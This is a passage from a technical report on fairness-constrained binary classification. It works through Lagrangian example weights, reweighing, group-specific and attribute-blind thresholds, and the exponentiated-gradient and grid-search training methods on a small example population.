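Attribute-blind classifiers may need flipped labels even at the optimum. Suppose the classifier sees only one yes-or-no feature, which 30 of the 60 people in group a and 16 of the 40 in group b have. Let η be 0.9 for people with the feature and 0.1 for everyone else. Accepting those with the feature gives the lowest error and a gap of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If ε is 0.05, the way to narrow the gap that adds the least error is to refuse some of these people at random. Refusing all 46 would add 0.368 to the error and remove the whole gap, so the error rises by 3.68 per unit of gap removed.

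At λ = 3.68, the false-negative weight in group a is −5.13 and the false-positive weight in group b is −8.2. After the labels of the negatively weighted examples are flipped, every example in group a has the label 0 and every example in group b has the label 1. The original labels now affect only the weights. In group a, examples originally labeled 0 weigh 7.13 and those originally labeled 1 weigh 5.13. λ is so large because the feature is nearly as common in one group as in the other, so a blind rule has to change many decisions to move the gap slightly.

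### Two costs for each example

Agarwal and colleagues write the same problem in a form that needs no separate rule for negative weights. Each training example has a cost C⁰ for labelling it 0 and a cost C¹ for labelling it 1, and the learner minimises the total. In the notation used here, the costs are

C⁰ = y in both groups,

C¹ = 1 − y + λ/π_a in group a,

C¹ = 1 − y − λ/π_b in group b.

Each acceptance in group a adds a penalty of λ/π_a, and each acceptance in group b subtracts λ/π_b. Neither amount depends on the label, just as the gap does not. The class weights depend on the label only because they express these amounts in terms of errors. At λ = 0.10, accepting all 100 people would add 60 penalties of 0.167 and subtract 40 amounts of 0.25. Both total 10, so they cancel, which is consistent with a gap of zero.

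We can recover weighted examples by giving each example the weight |C⁰ − C¹| and the label with the lower cost. The table shows these weights and labels for two values of λ.

| Group | Recorded label | C⁰ | C¹ at λ = 0.10 | Weight and label | C¹ at λ = 0.50 | Weight and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.833, label 1 | 0.833 | 0.167, label 1 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1.167 | 1.167, label 0 | 1.833 | 1.833, label 0 |
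| b | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 1.25, label 1 | −1.25 | 2.25, label 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75, label 0 | −0.25 | 0.25, label 1 |

The flip appears in the last row without special treatment. Some costs are negative, but adding a large enough constant to both costs of an example makes them positive without changing which classifier is best.

The formula that Agarwal and colleagues give for C¹ looks different, because they compare each group with the overall acceptance rate. For two groups with signed multipliers λ_a and λ_b, they add λ_a/π_a − λ_a − λ_b to the cost of accepting someone in group a. Putting everything over π_a gives

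(λ_a − π_aλ_a − π_aλ_b)/π_a = (π_bλ_a − π_aλ_b)/π_a = λ/π_a,

where the last step uses the earlier conversion λ = π_bλ_a − π_aλ_b. The same steps for group b give −λ/π_b. As a check, λ_a = 0.25 and λ_b = 0 correspond to λ = 0.10. The adjustments are then 0.25/0.6 − 0.25 = 0.167 in group a and −0.25 in group b, as before.

Assigning a penalty to each decision also works with more than two classes, where false positives and false negatives no longer cover every kind of mistake. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) constrains how often each group receives each possible label, so the penalty for a decision depends on the person's group and the label the classifier assigns.

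### The gap as an error in guessing the group

The balanced error that Menon and Williamson use to express the constraint gives a second route to weighted errors. Treat each decision as a guess about group membership, so that accepting someone means guessing group a and refusing someone means guessing group b. The guess is wrong for refused members of a and for accepted members of b. Its balanced error is

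bal(h) = ½[P(h=0|a) + P(h=1|b)] = ½[1 − P(h=1|a) + P(h=1|b)] = ½[1 − D(h)].

Rearranging gives the identity

D(h) = 1 − 2 bal(h).

The threshold rule in the worked population refuses 40% of group a and accepts 20% of group b. Its balanced error is the average of these two rates, 0.3, and the gap in acceptance rates is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. At exact parity the balanced error would be 0.5, the same as for a coin toss.

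Substituting the identity into the Lagrangian gives

L = err(h) − 2λ bal(h) + λ − ε(λ₊ + λ₋).

Training now minimises the class-weighted error in predicting the label minus the class-weighted error in guessing the group from the decision. The second error treats acceptance as a guess of a, so it gives weight λ/π_a to each refused member of a and λ/π_b to each accepted member of b. Menon and Williamson remark that a trade-off between two errors usually involves their sum. Here the group error is subtracted because fairness requires the decision to be a poor guide to group membership. Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms*, use the same kind of difference for equal opportunity, where the group error covers only people with y = 1.

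Multipliers from different papers can be on different scales. Menon and Williamson's label error is half the usual error rate when false positives and false negatives count equally. Their group error equals 2π_aπ_b bal(h) when its cost parameter is π_a. Under these conventions, a multiplier of 0.10 here corresponds to 0.10/(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.208 in their notation.

The minus sign can also disappear. Subtracting an error in guessing the group is the same, up to a constant, as adding an error in guessing the opposite group:

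err(h) + λD(h) = err(h) + λ[P(h=1|a) + P(h=0|b)] − λ.

For positive λ, a developer can implement this by entering each person in the training data twice. The first copy has the recorded label and weight 1. The second has label 0 and weight λ/π_a if the person is in group a, or label 1 and weight λ/π_b if the person is in group b. All the weights are positive, so no labels need flipping.

A label flips when the copy with the opposite label outweighs the copy with the recorded label. For someone in group b with the recorded label 0, at λ = 0.10, the copy labeled 0 has weight 1 and the copy labeled 1 has weight 0.25, so the net weight is 0.75 on the label 0. At λ = 0.5, the copy labeled 1 has weight 1.25, so the net weight is 0.25 on the label 1.

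Doubling the data and netting out the weights are equivalent when training minimizes the number of errors, but they can lead to different classifiers when a smooth loss replaces the count. Menon and Williamson point out that their objective, which contains a difference of two errors, generally becomes non-convex and harder to minimize when both errors are replaced with convex losses. The objective on the doubled data set only adds losses, so it stays convex when the losses are convex.

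### Reweighing before training

Weighting examples by group and label is older than this reduction. In *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012), Kamiran and Calders proposed reweighing, a method that calculates the weights from the data before any training takes place. The documentation of a software library from the company Holistic AI gives the formula. The weight of an example is the probability that its group and label would have together if they were independent, divided by the probability that they actually have:

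w(g, y) = P(g) P(y) / P(g, y).

In the worked example, 45% of people have label 1, so the weight for members of group a with label 1 is 0.6 × 0.45/0.318 = 0.849. The same calculation gives the other weights.

| Group | Label | Lagrangian weight at λ = 0.10 | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| a | 0 | 1.167 | 1.170 |
| b | 1 | 1.250 | 1.364 |
| b | 0 | 0.750 | 0.821 |

The two sets of weights are close, and here they lead to the same classifier. Under reweighing, accepting the twelve people in group b with η = 0.4 gives a weighted error of 12 × 0.6 × 0.821 = 5.9, and refusing them gives 12 × 0.4 × 1.364 = 6.5, so the best rule accepts them. All other decisions are the same as under the original threshold rule, and the gap is 0.1.

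But reweighing always gives this gap in this population, because its formula contains neither λ nor ε. The gap suits a tolerance of 0.1 but exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. At a tolerance of 0.25, reweighing gives up more accuracy than necessary, with an error of 0.246 instead of 0.234. With Lagrangian weights, a program can measure the gap after training, adjust λ and train again, for instance with the exponentiated-gradient algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues.

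The example also contradicts Holistic AI's claim that reweighing "ensures that the learned model is free from discrimination", at least if discrimination means a difference in acceptance rates. The weights make the label independent of the group in the training data, since both groups then have a weighted base rate of 0.45, but the features still depend on the group. Group a still has more people with a high η, and the classifier still accepts more of its members. AIF360, another fairness library, describes its version more cautiously as a way to ensure fairness "before classification".

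Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) make a similar point in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* about data that a developer has altered more thoroughly, so that the features and labels are both independent of the group. A classifier trained on this data will satisfy parity on it, but at decision time the classifier receives people's real features, which may still differ between the groups.

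In experiments on census, criminal-justice and law-school data, Agarwal and colleagues found that reweighing gave an efficient trade-off between error and gap but often left a substantial gap. They also note that their own method can produce the reweighing weights, but only under equalised odds. Under demographic parity, the two weights in each group add up to 2, because the constraint term raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other. In the example above, the reweighing weights add up to 2.02 in group a and 2.18 in group b. Because these sums differ, no value of λ can produce the reweighing weights, even after rescaling. Equalised odds removes this restriction by using separate multipliers for people with y = 1 and people with y = 0.

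Kamiran and Calders also describe "massaging", which, according to Agarwal and colleagues, trains an ordinary classifier and then relabels training examples close to its decision boundary until the disparity in the data is gone. The flipping in the Lagrangian method instead depends on λ and applies to every example with a given group and label, however far it is from the boundary. In the same experiments, relabelling often produced classifiers that another method could beat on error or gap without doing worse on the other measure.

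### What the learner must accept

A standard learner needs to accept a non-negative weight for each training example and a label that may differ from the recorded one, but it needs no information about groups or fairness. The developer needs group membership to calculate the weights, but can leave it out of the features to make the classifier attribute-blind. Agarwal and colleagues used the weighted versions of logistic regression and boosted decision trees in scikit-learn, a common Python library. The experiments in *OmniFair* also include random forests and neural networks.

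If each group has its own model, each model needs only one weight per class, because all examples with the same group and label have the same weight. Zeng and colleagues train attribute-aware classifiers this way. Their weights are half those derived above, which does not change the best classifier. However, rescaling can matter in software that penalizes complex models, because it changes how much the errors count relative to the penalty.

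For learners that don't accept weights, Zeng and colleagues duplicate or remove training examples until the share of each combination of group and label is proportional to its original share times its weight. At λ = 0.10, resampling the worked population to 100 people would give the following counts.

| Group | Label | Original number | Number after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 31.8 | 27.6 |
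| a | 0 | 28.2 | 34.3 |
| b | 1 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| b | 0 | 26.8 | 20.9 |

Resampling adds randomness, since a different draw of examples can produce a different classifier. When the program retrains at many values of λ, the gap may change for reasons unrelated to λ. Zeng and colleagues therefore keep the previous sample and add or remove only as many examples as the new weights require. In their simulations, this was more stable than drawing a new sample each time.

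Resampling and weighting gave almost identical results in a simulation with 10,000 training examples. With a tolerance of 0.10, both had an average gap of 0.100 on new data. Accuracy was 0.735 with resampling and 0.736 with weighting, against a best possible 0.736. With a tolerance of zero, both had an average absolute gap of 0.013 and an accuracy of 0.722, against a best possible 0.727. The conditions were favourable, because Zeng and colleagues used logistic regression on data for which the best rule in each group is linear.

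The theory assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, but in practice it often doesn't. Suppose the learner returns the original threshold rule at λ = 0.10, with a weighted error of 0.242, when 0.236 is possible. With ε = 0.1, the computed dual value would then be 0.252 instead of 0.246. A permitted classifier has an error of 0.246, so 0.252 is not a lower bound on the error of permitted classifiers, and a stopping test that relies on it could end training too early.

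## The best classifier for a fixed multiplier

For a fixed λ, the objective err(h) + λD(h) is a sum with one term per person, and the decision on one applicant does not change another applicant's term. An unrestricted classifier can therefore minimise the sum by choosing, for each applicant, whichever decision, accept or refuse, gives that term the smaller value. Given η, comparing the two values gives a formula for the best classifier.

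### A threshold for each group

Refusing a member of group a costs η in expected errors. Accepting the same person costs 1 − η in expected errors plus the parity penalty λ/π_a. Acceptance is cheaper when 1 − η + λ/π_a < η, which rearranges to

η > 1/2 + λ/(2π_a) in group a.

In group b each acceptance earns a credit of λ/π_b instead, so the condition is

η > 1/2 − λ/(2π_b) in group b.

At λ = 0.10 these formulas give the thresholds found earlier, 0.583 and 0.375, and so a gap of 0.1.

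The decision for each kind of applicant flips at λ = π_a(2η − 1) in group a and at λ = π_b(1 − 2η) in group b. The table shows the results for the example population as λ rises from zero.

| λ | New decision | Rate in a | Rate in b | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.08 | none | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.222 |
| 0.08 to 0.12 | accept η = 0.4 in b | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.246 |
| 0.12 to 0.32 | refuse η = 0.6 in a | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.282 |
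| 0.32 to 0.48 | accept η = 0.1 in b | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.442 |
| above 0.48 | refuse η = 0.9 in a | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.586 |

Zeng and colleagues prove that the gap never increases with λ, and that the error never decreases as λ moves away from zero in either direction. The best multiplier is therefore the one closest to zero that brings the gap within the tolerance, and a one-dimensional search can find it.

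Their paper contains two errors that affect implementations. The corollary giving the thresholds for demographic parity has λ/π_a where the general theorem has λ/(2π_a). With λ = 0.10, the misprint would give thresholds of 0.667 and 0.25 and a gap of −0.2 instead of 0.1. The pseudocode for the search also lowers the upper end of the interval when the gap is still too large. It should raise the lower end, because a larger λ is needed.

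The search can stay within the earlier bound on |λ|, which is the smaller group's share, because the threshold in group b has already fallen to zero at λ = π_b = 0.4. It can therefore start with the interval from 0 to 0.4, whereas Zeng and colleagues start with 0 to 1.

### People exactly at a threshold

At λ = 0.08 the threshold in group b is exactly 0.4, so the formula does not determine the decisions for the twelve people with η = 0.4. As before, accepting half of them at random meets a tolerance of 0.25 exactly.

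Some derivations exclude such ties by assumption. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, require η to have a continuous distribution within each group, so that no single value has positive probability. They then set the absolute gap equal to ε and solve for λ. This equation has no solution for the worked population with ε = 0.25, because the gap jumps from 0.4 to 0.1 at λ = 0.08. Zeng and colleagues make a similar assumption in their main results and treat the general case in an appendix.

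The assumption is reasonable when the features include finely graded measurements. Singer and colleagues consider it too strict for crowdsourced labels, where the only information about an item may be a handful of votes. Five annotators who each answer yes or no can produce only 32 patterns, so many items share the same η.

Their theorem covers ties directly. Everyone at group a's threshold receives an acceptance probability ω_a, and everyone at group b's threshold receives ω_b. When λ is positive, these two probabilities must make the gap exactly ε. In the worked population nobody in group a is at the threshold of 0.567, so ω_a has no effect and the condition is

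0.6 − (0.2 + 0.3ω_b) = 0.25,

which gives ω_b = 0.5.

If both groups have people at their thresholds, several pairs (ω_a, ω_b) may satisfy the condition, and Singer and colleagues choose the pair with the smallest sum. This choice affects people even though it changes neither the error nor the gap. If the twelve people in group b had η = 0.35 instead of 0.4, their decision would flip at λ = 0.12, as it does for the eighteen people in group a with η = 0.6. For ε = 0.25, the condition would then be ω_a − ω_b = 0.5.

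With the smallest-sum pair, ω_a = 0.5 and ω_b = 0, the classifier refuses nine of the eighteen in group a and leaves group b unchanged. With ω_a = 1 and ω_b = 0.5, it refuses none of the eighteen and accepts six more people in group b. Both pairs raise the error rate by 0.018, but the first results in 35 loans and the second in 50. The construction in Zeng and colleagues' appendix also gives the first pair, because it refuses everyone at a threshold and then accepts only as many as the gap requires. A lender who would rather close the gap by accepting more people can use the second pair with the same accuracy.

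Estimated probabilities rarely equal a threshold exactly, so Singer and colleagues treat any estimate within 0.00001 of it as a tie and search a grid of values for ω_a and ω_b. Another approach, which they take from Denis and colleagues, adds a little random noise to every estimate. This puts tied people in a random order, so the continuous formula applies.

### When the classifier does not see the group

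An attribute-blind classifier cannot charge the penalty to members of group a alone. It can only charge everyone with the same features the average penalty for people like them. Let P(a|x) be the probability that someone with features x belongs to group a. Accepting such a person adds λP(a|x)/π_a − λP(b|x)/π_b to the parity term, so the best rule accepts when

2η(x) − 1 > λ[P(a|x)/π_a − P(b|x)/π_b].

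The bracket equals (P(a|x) − π_a)/(π_aπ_b). When λ is positive, the threshold is above 1/2 for features that are more common in group a and below 1/2 for those more common in group b. If the features determine the group, the bracket is 1/π_a or −1/π_b and the rule reduces to the two group thresholds. Menon and Williamson derived an equivalent rule and wrote that they knew of no earlier work on the best classifier for approximate constraints.

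A blind rule can behave quite differently from group thresholds. Suppose the classifier's only input in the worked example is whether an applicant is strong, middling or weak, and each band contains one kind of applicant from each group.

| Band | People in a | People in b | η(x) | Share in group a | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 18 | 8 | 0.869 | 0.692 | 0.385 |
| middling | 18 | 12 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 0 |
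| weak | 24 | 20 | 0.155 | 0.545 | −0.227 |

Without a constraint, the blind classifier accepts the strong and middling bands. The attribute-aware classifier accepts the same people at λ = 0.10, so both classifiers have a gap of 0.1 and an error of 0.246.

Now let ε be 0.05. Refusing the middling applicants, the obvious ones to reconsider, would leave the gap unchanged because they make up 30% of each group. Without using the group attribute, a classifier meets this tolerance with the least error by refusing half of the strong applicants at random. This requires λ = 1.92, far above the bound of 0.4 for attribute-aware classifiers, and raises the error to 0.342. An attribute-aware classifier meets the same tolerance with an error of 0.252 by refusing three of the eighteen people in group a with η = 0.6.

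Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, rewrite the blind rule as a correction to the ordinary classifier. They give each case a "bias score", which in this report's notation is the bracket divided by 2η(x) − 1. The rule flips the ordinary decision when λ times the score exceeds 1, so as λ increases from zero, the cases with the highest scores flip first.

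Chen and colleagues motivate the score with research on university admissions, in which narrowing a gender gap typically disadvantaged borderline applicants. The attribute-aware rule follows this pattern, since it first changes decisions for people with η = 0.4 and 0.6. In the three-band example, however, the strong band has a score of 0.52, the weak band 0.33 and the middling band zero. This counts against Chen and colleagues' view that the score measures fairness in each individual case, because a person's score depends heavily on who else shares their features.

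### Several sensitive features and many classes

With several sensitive features, such as sex and race, each gap adds its own multiplier and bracket to the right-hand side of the blind rule. Chen and colleagues prove that the best correction flips a decision when a weighted sum of the bias scores exceeds 1, provided the scores have a joint continuous distribution. A tighter tolerance can then reverse an earlier flip. In their simulation with equalised odds, which also imposes two constraints, some decisions that flipped at a tolerance of 0.15 flipped back at 0.01. This cannot happen with a single parity gap, because each case's decision changes at only one value of λ.

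For one sensitive feature with more than two groups, Zeng and colleagues prove, for exact parity only, that the thresholds are 1/2 + λ_k/(2π_k), where the λ_k add up to zero. They leave the case of a positive tolerance to later work, because nobody knows in advance which inequalities will hold with equality. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) cover approximate constraints with several sensitive features.

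Some classifiers choose among more than two labels, like the hiring tool that Denis and colleagues mention, which gave candidates one to five stars. They limit the gap for every label k and give each label its own signed multiplier λ_k. If P_k is the probability of label k given a person's features and group, the best classifier chooses

the label with the largest P_k − λ_k/π_a in group a,

the label with the largest P_k + λ_k/π_b in group b.

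With two labels, 0 and 1, this is the earlier threshold rule with λ = λ₁ − λ₀. In 2026, Singer and colleagues extended the result to discrete data by adding tie probabilities. With many labels, these probabilities become cumbersome to write down, so in practice they don't use the tie formula and recommend random noise instead.

### Changing thresholds without retraining

The formulas keep λ separate from the probabilities a developer learns from data, η(x) and possibly P(a|x). Menon and Williamson point out that a developer can therefore fit these probabilities once, for instance by logistic regression, and change λ without retraining. The attribute-aware version needs one probability model, which includes group membership as a feature. The blind version also needs a second model to predict the group from the other features.

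Zeng and colleagues fit η in each group, calculate the two thresholds for a trial value of λ, measure the gap and adjust λ by bisection. Chen and colleagues calculate the bias score of every case in a validation set, sort the cases by score and try each score as the cut-off. They keep the most accurate cut-off that satisfies the tolerance.

Both procedures depend on accurate probabilities, and a model can classify well without producing them. Suppose an overconfident model assigns almost everyone in group b either a very high or a very low η. The decision for someone with an estimate of 0.01 flips at λ = 0.392, and the decision for someone with 0.001 flips at 0.399, so a tiny change in λ may reverse hundreds of decisions. Singer and colleagues had a related problem with one method for combining annotators' votes. Its estimates were so close to 0 or 1 that the numerical search returned λ =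 0, and they had to spread out the highest estimates first.

Poor probability estimates mainly reduce accuracy. A developer can measure the demographic-parity gap directly from the decisions, and Singer and colleagues note that their method still meets the tolerance when the estimates are bad. The gap will vary somewhat on new data.

### Constrained training compared with later adjustment

When the classifier can use group membership and can be any function of its inputs, weighted training and re-thresholding have the same optimal rule. They differ only in estimation error and computing time.

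The simulation by Zeng and colleagues described earlier was an easy test. In it, re-thresholding and weighted training had the same average accuracy to three decimal places at all four tolerances, which ranged from zero to 0.30.

Zeng and colleagues also trained small neural networks on three real datasets: Adult (the census data), COMPAS (whether defendants reoffend), and a law-school admissions dataset. They repeated each experiment 50 times with different random splits into training and test data. The table gives the average absolute gap on the test data for some of their tolerances, with standard deviations in brackets.

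| Data | Tolerance | Weighted training | Re-thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 0.017 (0.020) | 0.006 (0.004) |
| Adult | 0.08 | 0.079 (0.011) | 0.082 (0.011) |
| COMPAS | 0.06 | 0.087 (0.047) | 0.062 (0.034) |
| COMPAS | 0.18 | 0.180 (0.045) | 0.177 (0.040) |
| Law school | 0 | 0.007 (0.005) | 0.004 (0.003) |
| Law school | 0.032 | 0.036 (0.007) | 0.032 (0.005) |

Re-thresholding came closer to the tight tolerances, and the methods differed little at looser ones. It was also simpler to run because it started from a trained network, whereas weighted training had to update λ fifteen times during training. Zeng and colleagues discuss accuracy on these datasets separately for each type of method, so their experiments do not establish which of the two is more accurate.

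Singer and colleagues found similar evidence in a different task when they compared their thresholds with FairTD, which corrects annotators' biases while combining their votes. The thresholds did as well as FairTD or better when applied to a simple majority vote. On two larger collections of online comments, FairTD had not finished after 30 hours, while the thresholds took less than two seconds. The thresholds also outperformed a method that flips decisions without using probabilities, especially at small tolerances, which suggests that most of the benefit of adjustment comes from knowing which decisions were close.

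The people who ran these comparisons had developed the adjustment methods themselves, which weakens the comparisons as evidence. Zeng and colleagues had less reason to favour one side, since they proposed both methods in the table. On present evidence, a developer who is allowed to use group membership and has a good probability model gains little from constrained training.

### Missing group membership and restricted models

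Applicants may not disclose their group, or a developer may leave it out at decision time because separate thresholds could raise legal objections. Re-thresholding then requires the second model, which estimates P(a|x), and an organisation may be reluctant to run software that guesses each applicant's race or sex. Weighted training uses group membership only to fit the classifier, and Zeng and colleagues prove that it leads to the same blind rule.

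The second model can also introduce errors. In the three-band example, suppose it estimates the share of group a among middling applicants as 0.62 instead of 0.60. At λ = 1.92 the threshold for this band rises from 0.5 to 0.58, and the classifier refuses all thirty people in it. The error rate goes up by 0.012 and the gap does not change. The risk is greatest when the features predict the group poorly, because λ then has to be large and magnifies every error in the estimate of P(a|x). Weighted training avoids a separate group model, although it has to learn the same boundary from the same limited data.

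Adjustment has still done well in experiments where group membership was unavailable at decision time. Chen and colleagues tested it on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and report better results than with methods that intervene during training. Menon and Williamson combined two logistic regressions on German credit data, where the groups were people older and younger than 25. Their method was generally competitive with one that builds a smooth version of the constraint into training, and had a lower balanced error when the parity requirement was strict.

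The argument for constrained training is stronger when the model has to be simple. Deciding case by case requires a classifier that can treat any two kinds of applicant differently, which a small decision tree or a short scorecard cannot do. Suppose a model can use only one yes-or-no question in each group of the worked population. Ordinary training separates the 24 people with η = 0.2 from the rest of group a, and the 8 people with η = 0.8 from the rest of group b. This gives the original threshold rule, with an error of 0.222 and a gap of 0.4.

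This model does not distinguish among the other 32 members of group b, whose average η is 0.2125. If ε is 0.1, the adjustment that adds the least error is to accept twelve of them at random, which raises the error to 0.291. Refusing eighteen of the accepted people in group a at random would raise it even more. When retrained with the weights for λ = 0.10, the model splits group b differently. It separates the twenty people with η = 0.1 from the other twenty, whom it accepts, so the gap is 0.1 and the error is 0.246.

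Re-thresholding fails here because the first round of training discarded a distinction that mattered only after the threshold moved. Menon and Williamson cite a 2017 paper by Woodworth and co-authors that established limits on adjustment after training, and they suggest studying those limits for approximate constraints. A developer can often avoid the problem by fitting a richer probability model and adjusting that. A lender who must explain every decision with one or two questions cannot do this, and would do better to train under the constraint.

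## Finding the multipliers during training

Training under the constraint requires a value of λ, but the best value is not known in advance. A program has to start from a guess, fit a classifier, measure its demographic-parity gap, and adjust λ accordingly.

Agarwal and colleagues treat this process as a game between two players. A learner chooses a classifier to minimise the Lagrangian L, and a multiplier player chooses λ₊ and λ₋ to maximise it. The multiplier player gains by raising the multiplier on a violated inequality and lowering the multiplier on one that holds with slack. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. If the learner can randomise over classifiers, strong duality guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and the learner's randomised classifier at that equilibrium solves the constrained problem.

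### Gradient ascent on the worked population

The simplest rule for the multiplier player is gradient ascent. The derivative of L with respect to λ₊ is the violation D(h) − ε, so after each round the program replaces λ₊ with

λ₊ + s(D(h) − ε), or with zero if this is negative,

where s is a step size. The rule for λ₋ uses −D(h) − ε instead. The learner then fits the best classifier for the new prices. With ε = 0.25 and s = 0.2, λ₋ stays at zero and the first six rounds go as follows.

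| Round | λ₊ | Gap of the best response | Error | Average gap so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.222 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.222 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.222 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.246 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.222 | 0.340 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.246 | 0.300 |

From the third round on, λ₊ alternates between 0.06 and 0.09, on either side of the best value of 0.08. The classifier trained at 0.06 breaks the tolerance, and the one trained at 0.09 loses more accuracy than necessary. With a smaller step of s = 0.02, λ₊ takes 27 updates to pass 0.08 and then alternates between 0.078 and 0.081, but the gap still jumps between 0.4 and 0.1.

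The average of the trained classifiers, a randomised classifier that picks one of them with equal probability, does converge. Its gap is 0.28 after 10 rounds and 0.253 after 100. In this run λ₊ always equals s times the sum of all past violations, so after T rounds the average gap exceeds ε by λ₊/(sT). Since λ₊ stays below 0.1, this excess shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the average error approaches the optimum of 0.234.

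### The exponentiated-gradient algorithm

Agarwal et al. use a different update, exponentiated gradient, which scales the multipliers by a factor instead of adding to them. The program keeps a score for each of the two inequalities used here and starts both scores, θ₊ and θ₋, at zero. Each round has five steps.

1. Turn the scores into multipliers with λ₊ = B exp(θ₊) / (1 + exp(θ₊) + exp(θ₋)), and likewise for λ₋. B is the cap on their sum. The 1 in the denominator leaves part of the cap unused, so both multipliers can fall towards zero.
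2. Fit a classifier h to the weighted examples for λ = λ₊ − λ₋.
3. Average all the classifiers so far into a mixture, and average all the multipliers so far.
4. Stop if the two averages are close enough to an equilibrium.
5. Otherwise add s(D(h) − ε) to θ₊ and s(−D(h) − ε) to θ₋, and begin the next round.

The stopping test starts from the value of L at the two averages. One more weighted fit shows how far the learner could lower it against the average multipliers. The most that the multiplier player could reach against the mixture is the mixture's error plus B times its violation, if any. The program stops when neither player could gain more than a chosen accuracy ν. (The letter ν stood for a slack in the constraint for several groups, but here it measures how well the program has solved the game.)

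The next table shows four rounds with ε = 0.25, B = 1 and s = 1.

| Round | λ₊ | λ₋ | λ | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.195 | 0.238 | −0.2 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.109 | 0.1 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.321 | 0.176 | 0.145 | −0.2 | 0.282 |

The mixture of these four classifiers has a gap of 0.025 and an error of 0.258. At the averages, L is 0.115. The learner could lower it only to 0.111, but the multiplier player could raise it to 0.258 by setting both multipliers to zero. That difference of 0.143 is far above a target accuracy of 0.01, so the program continues. Both multipliers contribute to the difference because the mixture strictly satisfies both inequalities, so any positive multiplier lowers L. A little over half of the difference comes from λ₊ and the rest from λ₋.

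### The bound on the number of rounds

The proof that the averages approach an equilibrium uses the idea of regret. This is the amount by which the best fixed multipliers, chosen with hindsight, would have beaten the multipliers that the program actually used. After T rounds of exponentiated gradient, the average regret is at most

R = B log(K + 1)/(sT) + sρ²B,

where K is the number of inequalities and ρ is the largest absolute difference between any classifier's value and the limit. For any fixed multipliers λ′ and any classifier h,

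average of L(h_t, λ′) ≤ average of L(h_t, λ_t) + R ≤ average of L(h, λ_t) + R.

The second inequality holds because each h_t is the best response to λ_t. Since L is linear, the left side is the value of L for the mixture at λ′, and the right side is its value for h at the average multipliers, plus R. Therefore, neither player can gain more than R by switching from its average strategy to another.

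A step size of ν/(2ρ²B) makes the second term of R equal to ν/2, and the first term falls to ν/2 after 4ρ²B² log(K + 1)/ν² rounds. Agarwal and his co-authors compare each group with the overall rate, so |A| groups give 2|A| inequalities, and ρ is at most 2. The program therefore stops after at most

16B² log(2|A| + 1)/ν²

rounds. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, this is about 26 million. Every round trains a classifier, so at one second per fit the run could take almost ten months.

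Even then, the guarantee is loose. On the training data, the mixture's error is at most 2ν above the best permitted error, but its gap may exceed the tolerance by up to (1 + 2ν)/B, because breaking the constraint can lower the error by at most 1, while each unit of violation adds B to the objective. With the same settings, this excess can be as large as 0.102, so with a tolerance of 0.25 the gap is only guaranteed to be at most 0.352. To guarantee a violation of at most 0.01, B would have to be 102, which would raise the bound on the number of rounds to 2.7 billion.

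Both figures are pessimistic. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) prove a limit on the violation that is much smaller when B is large. In the present notation, the limit is 2ν divided by B minus the sum of the average multipliers. They also show that this sum cannot be large if some classifier satisfies the constraint by a wide margin. A classifier that refuses everyone satisfies both inequalities with a margin of 0.25, so the sum is below 1.02/0.25 = 4.08. The violation is then at most 0.02/(10 − 4.08) = 0.0034, a thirtieth of the earlier figure. For a tight tolerance the margin is small and this argument fails, but a developer can still read the average multipliers from the finished run.

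The bound on the number of rounds covers the worst case and assumes tiny steps. For B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the proof uses a step size of 0.000125. Boubekraoui and colleagues use a step size of 2.0 with B = 20, and say the original method uses these settings. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many rounds they needed, but they ran the algorithm on four datasets at tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, partly with boosted trees. This would hardly have been possible if each run had required millions of fits.

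### Grid search for two groups

With two groups, a developer can use a grid search instead of the game. This second method from the same paper trains one classifier for each value of λ on a grid, measures each classifier's error and gap, and lets the developer pick the preferred combination. The grid needs only one dimension because a single λ sets the costs for both groups.

In the worked population, a grid of λ values from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.05 requires nine fits but produces only four different rules, with gaps of 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.7. At ε = 0.25, the best permitted rule has a gap of 0.1 and an error of 0.246. A finer grid cannot improve on this, because the remaining 0.012 of excess error comes from using a deterministic rule. A coarser grid can do worse. With steps of 0.07, the grid jumps from 0.07 to 0.14 and misses the interval where the gap is 0.1, so the best permitted rule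 has a gap of −0.2 and an error of 0.282.

In experiments by Agarwal and his co-authors, grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but it performed almost the same as exponentiated gradient on test data. It is also simple and returns one ordinary classifier, which makes it an attractive choice for two groups. Four groups, however, need a three-dimensional grid, which requires 8,000 fits with 20 values in each dimension.

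### The cost of deploying a mixture

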